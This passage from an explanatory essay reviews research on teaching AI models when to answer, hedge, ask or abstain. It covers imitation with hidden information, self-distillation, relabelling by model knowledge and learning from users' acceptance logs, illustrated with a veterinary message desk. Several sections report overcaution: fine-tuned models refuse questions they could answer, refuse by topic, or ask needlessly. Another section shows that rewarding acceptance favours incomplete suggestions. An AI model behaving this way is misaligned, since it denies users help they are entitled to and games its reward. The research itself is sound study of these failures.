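Suppose the expert pulls a wrong lever 10% of the time and the signal is wrong 30% of the time. The learner pulls lever A at random and gets a negative signal. The probability that A is correct is now about 10%. But if the learner reasons as though the expert had made that pull, it puts the probability at 79%, because the expert is 36 times as likely to pull A when A is correct as when any other given lever is correct, and this outweighs the negative signal. If the learner keeps reasoning this way, each further pull of A makes it more certain that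 A is correct, even if every signal is negative.

The remedy is on-policy training, which trains the learner on situations that its own actions produce. In one such method, DAgger, the learner acts and the expert then shows what she would have done at each point. This teaches the learner that its own earlier actions are not evidence of anything. In the lever game, an on-policy learner matched the expert at every setting except where the signal was pure noise. Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed. Letting the learner see its last five time steps made behaviour cloning perform worse on average but caused no sharp decline with DAgger.

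An assistant cloned from a nurse's replies could develop the same fault. When the nurse wrote "60 mg" earlier in a conversation, the number came from the chart, so the assistant could learn to trust any dose already stated. If it then guessed 60 mg in its own first reply, it would treat that dose as settled when the owner asked how many tablets that is.

Swamy and colleagues also prove bounds on the average imitation gap, which they define as the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's. With on-policy training, the long-run gap is at most εH, where ε is the learner's eventual error in matching the expert and H is the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. For behaviour cloning, the bound adds up the errors from the start of the episode, and in some problems the gap is that large even though the error at each step shrinks to zero. On-policy training can therefore close the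 gap if the history eventually reveals the hidden fact, mistakes are recoverable, and the interaction lasts long enough.

Dosing doesn't meet these conditions. The owner may give the wrong dose before anyone corrects it. The proof also assumes that the hidden fact emerges whatever policy the learner follows. The levers give a signal after every pull, but the dog's weight may never come up unless the model asks. If a nurse with the chart corrected the model's practice replies, she would write "60 mg" each time and never "ask her", so the model would keep averaging over charts.

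### Finding the gap in the demonstrations

A developer who can't list everything the staff knew can still look for signs of that knowledge in their replies. Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's action from what the learner can see. The learner imitates the teacher where the auxiliary model predicts well and relies more on rewards where it predicts badly. They report that ADVISOR outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and existing combinations of the two on a set of simulated tasks.

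With free text, however, a bad prediction is hard to interpret. Suppose the nurses use three wordings equally often to tell an owner that the tablets can be given with food. A model that has learned this perfectly gives each wording a probability of 1/3, the same probability it gives each of the three doses.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, found a way to tell these situations apart. They collect two independent expert responses to each request and train a model to predict one, and then to predict the other with the first in view. If the model already knows how experts respond, seeing one response doesn't help it predict the other. If it is missing something that the experts knew, it does. Their confidence measure for a response y is

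C = P(first response is y) / P(second response is y, given that the first was y)

Two nurses with the same chart always give the same dose, so for 60 mg, C is (1/3)/1 = 1/3. Knowing one nurse's wording about food doesn't help predict another's, so for each of those replies, C is (1/3)/(1/3) = 1. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the share of its responses that no expert would give is at most 1 minus the average of C. For the doses, this upper bound is 2/3, which is how often the copy is wrong.

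They tested the method on a small language model trained to make true statements about the digits of π, such as that a certain digit is even. Its training covered early digits more often than later ones. When they grouped the model's statements by C, the share of false ones was generally slightly below 1 − C. Some values of C were above 1, which can't happen if the model is calibrated, so they suggest rejecting responses whose C is far from 1 in either direction.

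In another experiment, experts took short cuts across a frozen lake while avoiding an unsafe patch, which the model could see only half the time. Plain imitation would lead the model to cross at random whenever it couldn't see the patch. After the researchers set the model to reject any path whose C differed from 1 by more than 0.05, it walked round the lake when the patch was hidden.

The same rule would reject all three doses, and the model would abstain. It still wouldn't ask, because the nurses never did. The method also needs two replies to the same message from nurses who saw the same chart. If each nurse had guessed the weight independently, the model would learn that experts vary, and C would be 1 for a guess. C also doesn't detect mistakes that all the experts make, because it measures agreement with them.

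### A model taught by a better-informed copy of itself

When a model copies people, the effect of what they knew is hard to separate from the effects of their skill and style. In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same language model, but only the teacher receives extra information, such as a worked solution. In the on-policy version, the student attempts a problem. The teacher, given the solution, computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point in the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Robert and Qader (2026) count more than two hundred works in the field in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of this method in mathematics.

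*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how the extra information changes what the teacher writes. The researchers chose 100 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved between one-eighth and half of the time. They counted how often the model's working included any of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check". The rates in the last column are calculated from the paper's averages.

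| What the model could see | Correct | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Also a solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Also a response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Also the full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

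Much of the drop in doubt words comes from the shorter responses, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also falls by two thirds.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written with the full solution in view. Its score fell from 54.8% to 20.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500, an easier test. Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without the solution changed no score by more than four points. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the difference must come from how the responses reached them. With the solution in view, the model had little need to doubt or check its steps, and fine-tuning trained it to work the same way without the solution.

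On-policy self-distillation with the full solution also cut the AIME score, by about 40% of its value, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raised it slightly. To test whether the missing doubt words caused the drop, the researchers penalised those ten words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Responses became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but words such as "wait" and "check" often introduce a second look at a step, so the penalty may have suppressed the checking itself as well as the expression of doubt.

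The damage also depends on the task. Earlier work found that self-distillation made answers to chemistry questions shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry data contained only six main types of problem. In their experiments, models trained with self-distillation learned quickly from up to 128 mathematics problems but fell behind models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning at 512. A student model trained repeatedly on the same few kinds of problem may have little need to express doubt.

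Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) found in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that self-distillation improved on the original model, but by less as models grew. The gain was 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion. To measure where the solution helps, they cut off the student's attempts partway and let the model continue with or without the solution. When the original attempt had failed, the smallest model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. At 4 billion parameters, the gap on failed attempts was smaller, with 67% correct with the solution and 50% without it.

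The teacher's hidden information therefore matters most on attempts that are going wrong, and these made up about 70% of the training. Hossain and colleagues' alternative, OASIS, trains only on attempts that reach the correct answer. It shows the teacher another of the student's attempts instead of the solution, usually one without a verified answer. Models trained this way scored 3.2 to 3.8 points higher than the original models at all three sizes.

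They also prove that the student's best policy is again an average over what the teacher might have seen. The remaining loss equals the information the teacher's action carries about the hidden context. For the three equally likely doses, this is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and training cannot remove it. On average, the student's probabilities are at least as spread out as the teacher's.

This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that students express less doubt, because a student can be uncertain without saying so. At the message desk, the copy divides its probability evenly among three doses, but each reply gives only a number, with no expression of doubt.

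Robert and Qader give reasons to be cautious about all such results. The AIME has thirty questions, so a single question changes the score by more than three points, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can be up to fifteen points apart. Kim and colleagues' 35-point drop is too large to be explained by this random variation. Hossain and colleagues' gains are much smaller, although they averaged over repeated samples and three competitions, which reduces the variation. Robert and Qader also warn that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models, the family that Hossain and colleagues used. All of these experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, so they don't establish that a student model would stop hedging or asking when it talks to a user.

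### An information checklist

Before collecting demonstrations, a developer can list everything the demonstrators will be able to see or draw on, including open screens, earlier phone calls, colleagues within earshot, tools, and knowledge from training and experience. This works best if the developer watches them work and asks questions as they go, because a nurse, for example, may not remember a month later that she glanced at a chart. As a further check, a colleague who sees only what the model sees can read some of the replies and say whether she could have written them. If she couldn't, something is missing from the list.

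The developer can cross off anything that doesn't affect which reply is right, such as the rota, and then needs to decide what to do about each remaining item.

| What the nurse had | What the developer can do |
| --- | --- |
| The dog's chart | Supply it to the model, or hide it from the nurse |
| A phone call with the owner that morning | Have the nurse record what she learned from it |
| Her knowledge of drugs | Test the model on the same drugs and record where it falls short |
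| Quick mental arithmetic | Measure the model's error rate and set its calculator use accordingly |

- **Supply it.** The model needs the information in use as well as in training. If the chart system sometimes fails, some demonstrations should come from nurses who had no chart either. Otherwise the model has no example of what to do without one.
- **Remove it.** A nurse who sees only the owner's message will ask for the weight, and the model can usefully copy that. This slows her down, and it can't remove what she knows about drugs, so her replies may still be too confident for the model.
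- **Record it.** If the developer can do neither, the nurse can note which facts she used and what they were. A note such as "weight from chart, 12 kg" marks a reply that the model shouldn't copy as it stands, and the developer can then drop it or relabel it. Logs from real use need the same kind of note, because a reason that nobody wrote down is much harder to recover later.

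## Turning human demonstrations into training labels

When a nurse has noted "weight from chart, 12 kg" beside her reply, the developer knows that the model shouldn't copy "Give her 60 mg." The owner's message is still useful for training, but somebody has to decide how the model should respond to it. A person can usually tell by reading the message whether it leaves out a fact, but the developer has to test the model when the right response depends on the model's knowledge of a drug.

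### Full replies and response labels

A demonstration can be a full written reply or just a label that names the right type of response. A model can learn from the reply "How much does she weigh? The dose depends on it" that it should ask, what to ask and how to phrase it. From the label "ask", it can learn only that it should ask. But labels are quicker to produce and easier to check, since two nurses who would word the question differently can still agree on the label.

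Labeling a message also requires the nurse to judge what the model should do with the information it has, whereas writing a reply requires her to do her usual job with the information she has. She can have the chart open and still correctly label the dog message "ask", as long as she knows that the model can't see the chart.

### What annotators need to be told

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, train models that can call tools, such as a search engine or a database, during a conversation. Their labelling rules give each labelled turn one of four labels. A larger language model did the labelling, but people could follow the same rules. The examples in the last column are invented.

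| Label | When it applies | At the message desk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | The conversation or general knowledge is enough | "Is chocolate bad for dogs?" |
| Tool call | A tool is needed, and the model has every detail the tool requires | The model can open charts, and the owner has given the dog's name |
| Request for information | Something essential is missing, and the user can supply it | A dose question with no weight and no chart |
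| Cannot answer | The model lacks the means or the authority, and no reply from the user would change that | "Please change her prescription." |

Zhou and colleagues warn labellers not to use "request for information" as a cautious default. If the model already has enough information to answer or act, the right label is the one for answering or acting. If no realistic reply from the user would help, the right label is "cannot answer".

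Human annotators need this warning too. They don't have to answer the questions, so "ask" looks like a harmless label when they are unsure. But a model trained on many such labels will ask owners for details it already has or doesn't need.

A veterinary practice would have to add to these rules, because "cannot answer" covers both abstaining and deferring, and the rules have no label for a hedge. The annotators also need to know how serious each kind of mistake is, since two careful nurses who disagree about how bad a wrong dose is could label the same message differently.

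Annotators should see each conversation only up to the point where the model has to choose. Zhou and colleagues' labeller reads the whole conversation before picking at most two turns to label, so it can use information the model didn't have at the time. In one of their test conversations, a user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist but doesn't name the company, Zeta Corp, until later. The model should first ask which company the user means, but an untrained model assumed it was Apple. A labeller that has already seen the name might mark the first turn as a tool call, which would train the model to act on information it doesn't have.

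The labeller also receives a running count of its labels, with an instruction to prefer the rarer ones when several turns are equally suitable. This keeps unusual responses in the training data, but may make them much more common there than in real conversations. A developer who does this should check that the trained model doesn't ask too often.

### When a person's "I don't know" is the label

Labels can also cause the reverse problem that Schulman described, if annotators mark a question "I don't know" because they can't answer it themselves.

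Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models on labels of this kind in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*. They started with questions about photographs, each answered by several people, and selected for training the 13,807 questions that at least one person had answered with something like "unknown", "not sure" or "don't know". They then used language models to turn the human answers into full replies that expressed doubt.

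Cha and colleagues describe one group of these questions as ones that a human may not be able to answer but a "robot might", such as which city a photo shows. After training, LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images, expressed doubt on 92% of this group, up from 6%. They count this as an improvement, but it makes a model that can recognise the city less useful. The test didn't check whether LLaVA-1.5 could do so.

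### Relabelling by what the model knows

The main fix is to test the model on each question and base the label on the result. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses steps 2 to 5 of the following procedure, with "I don't know" as the only replacement.

1. Set aside the messages that lack a necessary fact. A person labels these.
2. Have the model answer each remaining question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
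3. Compare each answer with a reference answer.
4. If the share of right answers reaches a chosen cut-off, use one of the model's own right answers as the training reply.
5. If it doesn't, use "I don't know", a hedge or a handover instead.

Step 4 keeps the model's own answer because the nurse's could include other facts the model doesn't know, such as a drug to avoid with the tablets.

Suppose five owners each name a product and ask about it. The counts of right answers in this table are invented. The last column is based on the payoffs from the worked example for when the owner can't settle the doubt and no colleague is available. The share of right answers is used as the probability of being right.

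| Question | Right out of 10 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 1.0 | Label by payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this chocolate poisonous to dogs? | 10 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Can these tablets go with food? | 8 | Answer | Answer | "I don't know" | Hedge |
| How long do these ear drops keep once opened? | 6 | Answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Hedge |
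| How many days can she safely take this? | 3 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Abstain |
| How often do I repeat this new tick tablet? | 0 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Abstain |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.0 reduces the number of answers from three to one without any change to the model. A single cut-off of 1.0 also treats the tablets and the tick treatment the same way, while the payoffs distinguish between them. If a nurse were available, all but the first question would go to her under the payoffs, because deferring is better than hedging below 0.82.

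Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on a question. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, it has a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰), so a cut-off of 1.0 would label the question "I don't know" about two times in three. With a cut-off of 0.8, a question the model gets right exactly 80% of the time falls short about one time in three. More samples would help, and a developer could drop the questions closest to the cut-off.

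The share of sampled answers that are right can also understate the model's accuracy in use. If six of ten sampled answers are right and the other four are all different, the right answer is probably the model's most likely one. A model set to give its most likely answer would then usually be right, but training with the cut-off of 0.8 would make it say "I don't know" instead.

### What the first experiments found

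*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler version with one answer per question. Each training reply was the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model's own answer had matched it and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. A variant replaced the reference answer with an expression of ignorance for every question the model had got wrong.

The variant of LLaMA-13B, an open model from 2023, was trained on 5,575 short factual questions, such as which country a politician is a citizen of. On new questions of the same kinds, it answered 44% and got 87% of those right. The same model with ordinary fine-tuning, which used the reference answer as the label for every training question, answered all the new questions and got 67% right.

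That is 38 right and 6 wrong answers per 100 questions with relabelling, compared with 67 right and 33 wrong without it. Relabelling therefore removed about 28 right answers and about 28 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the reward for a right one. With the penalty of 4 from the worked example, the relabelled model scores 0.16 per question and the ordinary one scores −0.67.

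The relabelled model mostly chose to answer questions it could already answer before fine-tuning. The original LLaMA-13B got 79% of the chosen questions right, compared with 42% of the full set. Relabelling did little for a weaker model, OpenLLaMA-3B, on a harder test of four-option exam questions. That model answered only 6% of the questions and got 22% of those right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

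Cheng and colleagues relabelled TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, for Llama-2-7b-chat. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a cut-off of 1.0, so a question counted as known only if all ten answers were correct. They tested the trained model on 11,313 further questions. The untrained model had answered 45% of these correctly all ten times, and the other 55% counted as unknown. In this table, a refusal is justified if the question counted as unknown.

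| Method | Right answers | Justified refusals | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to say "I don't know", no training | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the new labels | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse replies | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

Plain fine-tuning made the model too cautious. It gave wrong answers to only 6% of the questions, but it refused 19% that it had got right every time before fine-tuning, which is more than two fifths of the questions that counted as known. Training on pairs of ranked responses recovered many of the lost answers. The pairs ranked a right answer above "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer for unknown ones.

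The total is a poor way to compare models, because it counts a justified refusal the same as a right answer. A model that refused every question would score 55% on the trivia questions and 75% on a second set, which people had typed into Google. None of the trained models scored that high on the second set. Cheng and colleagues also report that the total rises with the cut-off. At least part of that rise may come from the scoring, because a higher cut-off marks more questions as unknown, so more refusals count as justified.

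To avoid committing to one cut-off, they also combined the labels from ten cut-offs and put a confidence level in front of each question to show which cut-off had produced its label. The resulting model answers more or less readily depending on the level in the prompt. A practice could set one level for questions about opening hours and a stricter one for questions about drugs, without training two models.

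### Facts that are new to the model

R-Tuning's main version trains the model to produce the right answer even to questions it got wrong. Two papers from 2024 suggest that this could do harm: *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, and *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kang, Wallace and colleagues. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, by Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), cites both for the finding that fine-tuning a model on things it doesn't know leads it to make things up more.

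This supports Schulman and Goldberg's 2023 argument. Kang and colleagues add that the labels on unfamiliar training examples affect how the model guesses later. If those labels all give confident doses, the model is likely to give a confident dose for an unfamiliar drug. The developer can use the same effect by labeling those examples "I don't know". Deleting them would also remove the harmful lesson, but it would leave the model with no example of what to do instead.

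### Cutting a reply where the knowledge runs out

Relabelling a whole reply wastes a lot when the reply is long. If a model gets the first four steps of a calculation right and the fifth wrong, "I don't know" throws away four good steps. HALT, the method of Franzmeyer and colleagues, instead edits the model's own draft:

1. The original model writes a draft, guided by four example questions with answers.
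2. Software splits the draft into fragments, such as single facts, steps or lines of code.
3. A larger language model, which has the reference answer, finds the fragments that are wrong.
4. If the fragments are separate facts, as in a biography, HALT removes the wrong ones. If each depends on those before it, as in mathematics, HALT cuts the draft at the first error and adds "Unsure from here."

HALT lets developers make the model more or less cautious. It collects several drafts for each question, ranks them by the share of correct fragments, and builds the training reply from a draft lower or higher in the ranking. In one example, the question is what fraction of a rectangle's area a triangle with the same base and height takes up. In the most cautious version, the training reply works out the triangle's area and stops. The middle version also gives the rectangle's area, and the least cautious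 version adds the final answer.

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained Llama3-70B on a mixture of biographies, mathematics, medical questions and code. With the cautious setting, 87% of the fragments in its replies were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. The replies were also much less complete. The abstract reports completeness at 53% of that achieved by ordinary fine-tuning, while the results section reports an average of 25%. These figures can both be right if ordinary fine-tuning produced a little under half of the desired content.

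They also compared HALT with Cheng and colleagues' all-or-nothing labels, using a score that weights correctness and completeness equally. On code, the same model scored 0.19 with all-or-nothing labels and 0.41 with HALT. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.44, so HALT is the better choice for code only if errors matter more than missing lines.

Removing individual facts creates a different risk, because the reader can't see that anything is missing. Suppose a draft about a drug correctly says how many tablets to give and to give them with food, but names the wrong drug to avoid. HALT would delete the last part, leaving a reply that looks complete but contains no warning. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a version that keeps doubtful fragments and marks them as uncertain. It kept about as much content as ordinary fine-tuning, and its unmarked fragments were about as reliable as those from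 standard HALT. They didn't test it on biographies, but for advice about medicines, marking seems safer than deleting.

### When the labels stop being right

Changing the model can make many labels wrong. When Cheng and colleagues gave the larger Llama-2-70b-chat its own labels, it answered 58% of the test questions correctly. The smaller model's labels counted only 45% as known, so they would have trained the larger model to refuse many questions it could answer.

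*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) sets each training reply according to what the model can answer with the retrieved documents it receives. A practice that gives its model a drug handbook should therefore sample the model's answers again with the relevant pages in the prompt. For a collection as large as the 87,622 questions that Cheng and colleagues used for training and validation, ten samples per question would produce about 876,000 replies each time the sampling is repeated.

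The method also needs a reference answer and a reliable way to compare it with the model's. Cheng and colleagues check whether the reply contains the reference answer, and on TriviaQA this check agrees with human judgement about 90% of the time. But it would mark "every 12 hours" as wrong if the reference were "twice a day". HALT's language-model checker can handle different wording, but on code it misjudged about one line in seven.

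One variant of R-Tuning sorts the questions without using reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labelled "I am unsure". This variant often matched or slightly outperformed the original method, but its training replies still used reference answers. It also counts a model as sure if it gives the same wrong answer ten times.

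Comparing the model's answers with a reference can't produce the label "ask". If doses of 40, 60 and 100 mg are equally likely in the dog example and the reference is the nurse's "60 mg", the model would be right about three times in ten. The procedure would then replace the dose with "I don't know", even though the owner could have supplied the dog's weight. A person therefore has to pick out the messages with missing facts before the sampling starts.

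### Learning the topic instead of the doubt

Suppose most of the "I don't know" examples happen to be about rabbits. The model could fit its training data well by refusing every question about rabbits, including those it can answer. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues build separate labels for each model, so that the labels depend on that model's knowledge and not on patterns in the questions.

When Llama-2-7b-chat was trained on labels made for other models, its total of right answers and justified refusals fell from 74.7% to 69.0% with Mistral's labels and 61.9% with Baichuan's. However, both sets contained many "I don't know" labels, so the drop could mean that the model had learned to refuse more often.

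The share of right answers among the questions it did answer is more informative. These figures are calculated from the paper's results.

| Source of the labels | Questions answered | Right among those answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 35% | 83% |
| Mistral | 22% | 85% |
| Baichuan | 11% | 84% |

A model that answers only the questions it knows best should become more accurate as it answers fewer. With the borrowed labels, Llama-2 answered far fewer questions but was hardly more accurate, which suggests that its refusals had little to do with what it knew.

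There is also evidence that relabelling teaches models more than which topics to decline. Zhang and colleagues tested the variant of LLaMA-13B on kinds of factual question that were absent from its training. It answered 30% of the questions and got 76% of those right, while the model given ordinary fine-tuning got 42% of all the questions right. Cheng and colleagues asked their trained models about invented creatures, and the one trained with plain fine-tuning refused 98% of the time. But the untrained model already refused 92% of the time when told it could refuse, and a model that refuses too much will do well on any test made up of questions that have no answer.

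A developer can make refusing by topic a less useful shortcut by including both known and unknown questions on each topic, in similar wording. After training, the developer can test the model on rabbit questions that it used to get right every time. If it now refuses many of them but still answers equally easy questions about dogs, it has probably learned to refuse based on the topic.

### What the staff still have to write

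None of this sampling shows how to express doubt well. Zhang and colleagues' variant drew on sixteen stock phrases, including "It is impossible to know." The trained model gave that reply when asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died. It was right not to guess, but the reply was false because he is known to have died in Paris. "I don't know" would have been true. At the message desk, an owner who reads that it is impossible to know whether two drugs are safe together might not ring the vet, who does know.

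When a nurse hedges, she can specify which part is doubtful and how to check it, as in "I think they keep for four weeks, but the leaflet will say." When she asks for the dog's weight, she might add that it is on the vaccination card. A model can usefully copy this kind of wording even when it can't copy her answers.

Staff may need to write only a few examples of hedged replies. When Cha and colleagues asked language models to express doubt without giving them examples, the models tended to write bare phrases such as "Cannot be determined." With a few examples in the prompt, the models also included whatever the human answers did support. For a question about the lettering on a ramp, one example said that the writer wasn't sure and then listed the likely readings. Cha and colleagues judged these replies much better, though they report no measurement of the improvement.

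Good wording can also be reused when the model changes. A new model requires new labels, but the nurses don't have to write their hedges and questions again if the developer stores each message, its reference answer, the staff's wording and the current label separately.

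## Reading users' logged choices as a training signal

Writing and checking labels takes staff time, and a practice has to repeat much of the checking whenever the model changes. Users' reactions take less work to collect, because they accumulate as soon as the assistant starts answering real messages. An owner who is told a dose might thank the assistant, reply "but she's only 4 kg", or give up and phone the practice.

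How much a developer can learn from a reaction depends on what the user knows. The owner knows what she meant but not the right dose, so her reaction is good evidence of whether the assistant understood her but weak evidence of whether the dose was right.

### What users' reactions record

| Reaction | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the reply | It looked useful | Whether it was right, and whether a question would have been better |
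| Rejects or ignores it | It didn't suit her at that moment | Whether it was wrong, badly timed or unread |
| Edits it | Which part she thought was wrong | Whether a question beforehand would have saved her the work |
| Rephrases her request | The assistant misread her, or she changed her mind | Which of the two happened |
| Complains | Something went wrong that she could notice | How many others had the same problem and kept quiet |
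| Rates it | How much she liked it | Whether she would give the same rating a week later |
| Interrupts | She wants to correct, redirect or stop the assistant | Whether it had made a mistake |

Logs also don't record what happens outside the product. A user who gives up and phones someone instead can look the same in the logs as one who got her answer and left.

### When a code suggestion is worth showing

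Tools such as GitHub Copilot suggest code in grey after the cursor while a programmer types. The programmer accepts a suggestion with a keystroke or rejects it by continuing to type. If the tool predicts a rejection, it can abstain by showing nothing.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when a suggestion saves time. Suppose the programmer needs W seconds to write the code herself. If the tool makes a suggestion, she waits L seconds for it and spends V seconds checking it. She then either accepts it and spends E seconds editing it, or rejects it and writes the code anyway. If she accepts with probability p, the suggestion route takes L + V + pE + (1 − p)W seconds on average. That is less than W when p is above

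P* = (V + L) / (W − E)

For example, if checking takes 4 seconds, waiting 1, writing 30 and editing 10, P* is (4 + 1)/(30 − 10), or 25%. P* resembles the threshold for answering instead of abstaining, but here p is the probability that the user accepts the reply, which may differ from the probability that the reply is right.

In practice, the researchers couldn't calculate P* for each suggestion because their best estimate of checking time explained only 13% of its variation. Instead, they predicted p and hid suggestions whose predicted p fell below a fixed cut-off. Their data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions in two weeks and accepted about one in five.

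The predictor used information such as the suggestion's length, Copilot's confidence and the programmer's last five actions. It correctly predicted whether the programmer would accept a suggestion 81% of the time, which isn't much better than always predicting rejection, which would be right nearly 80% of the time. But it could still identify suggestions that were especially likely to be rejected, sometimes before Copilot had generated them, which saves computing time.

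The researchers tested the method on past suggestions, so they knew what the programmers had done with each one. With one setting, it hid 25.3% of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. With another, it hid 52.9%, and they had rejected 91.3% of those. This table applies those percentages to 1,000 suggestions.

| Setting | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
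| Show everything | 1,000 | 225 | 775 | 22.5% |
| Hide 25.3% | 747 | 212 | 535 | 28% |
| Hide 52.9% | 471 | 179 | 292 | 38% |

The paper gives 45.6% for the last acceptance rate and states that this is probably too high. Its formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, when it should subtract 4.6% of all suggestions.

You can't tell from the acceptance rate alone which setting is best. The stricter setting hides 276 more suggestions per 1,000, and programmers had accepted about 12% of these. Hiding them saves time if P* is above 12% for most of them, and wastes time if P* is lower. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, and that only a user study could show whether the method makes programmers more productive.

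### Reasons missing from the log

A programmer may reject good code without looking at it because she is reading documentation. Mozannar and colleagues measured how much such unrecorded reasons matter, using an earlier study in which 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they were doing at each point, choosing from twelve states. A model's accuracy at predicting whether they would accept a suggestion rose from 61.9% to 83.6% when it was given these labels.

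Some of that gain may come from hindsight, because the programmers already knew which suggestions they had accepted when they chose the labels. But the gain is large enough to suggest that the programmer's state is a hidden confounder. Copilot shows a suggestion when she pauses, and she may pause because she is thinking about something else. If so, the same state of mind both triggers the suggestion and makes her ignore it. Statistical methods can correct for some influences on a log, but only with a record of those influences or strong assumptions about them.

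*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the developer's history and software predicted acceptance better than simple measurements of the suggestion did. The study analysed six months of logs from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company, with 66,329 interactions according to the abstract and 66,239 according to the body. Developers who had accepted a larger share of recent suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. The suggestion's length and its similarity to the preceding code made no significant difference.

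Their predictor was right 97.3% of the time on the most recent fifth of the data. Judging by the reported error rates, only about 10% of those suggestions were accepted, so predicting a rejection every time would have been right about 90% of the time. The most useful input was the version of the code editor, and without it accuracy fell to 89.9%. Acceptance was lower with newer versions. The company's explanation is that the model had learned from older code, so its suggestions became less relevant as the software around it changed.

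In the Copilot data, however, the predictor became much worse without information about the suggestion itself. The probability that it ranked a randomly chosen accepted suggestion above a randomly chosen rejected one fell from about 0.79 to 0.63. The results may differ because Mozannar and colleagues gave their predictor Copilot's confidence and a numerical summary of the code's content, while Jiang and colleagues measured little beyond length and similarity. Jiang and colleagues say the most important factor is whether the code matches the developer's intention, which the tool can't observe when it makes the suggestion.

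These predictors can help a tool decide when to interrupt someone, but their predictions are less suitable as labels for training a model to judge its own answers. A rejection from a developer who rejects nearly everything is weak evidence that the code was wrong.

### What happens when acceptance is the reward

A tool can also use predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show, but this favours incomplete suggestions. Suppose a suggestion has seven lines, and each has a 95% chance of being right if the lines before it are right. The first line is right 95% of the time, but the whole suggestion is right only about 70% of the time, so the tool's suggestions are more likely to be accepted if it offers one line at a time.

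Mozannar and colleagues tested this with correct solutions to 164 programming problems. They cut each solution off at every possible point and had a model trained on acceptances score the pieces. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the highest-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token. The bias toward short pieces may partly reflect the training data, since Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions.

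An assistant that answers in prose could develop a similar habit. "Weigh her before you give her anything" is easier to accept than full dosing instructions, but it omits the dose an owner may have wanted.

Another option is to reward the time saved. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) did this in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* for a system that completes words as people type. The system either shows a completion or waits. Waiting scores 0, an accepted completion scores its length minus a penalty for reading time, and an ignored one incurs only the penalty. They assumed that reading a character takes about a thirteenth of the time it takes to type it, and added a small fixed penalty for moving the eyes. Under these assumptions, a ten-character completion is worth showing if the user has at least a 9% chance of accepting it.

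Waiting can also provide information. If someone has typed "th" and could mean "this" or "they", the next letter shows which, just as asking would, but without giving the user a question to read. Chitnis and colleagues prove that a system that plans ahead will sometimes wait when one that considers only the current step would guess. However, in simulations with an ideal user, they found no evidence that reinforcement learning improved typing speed over a fixed threshold.

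They also tested nine people and found that looking at a completion took about 10 milliseconds when it matched the intended word and 50 when it didn't, regardless of its length. A system designed only for speed could therefore show completions very freely. Earlier research cited by Chitnis and colleagues found that people often like completions even when these slow them down, so a reward based on typing speed would not capture whatever those people value.

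### Cursor's training on accepted suggestions

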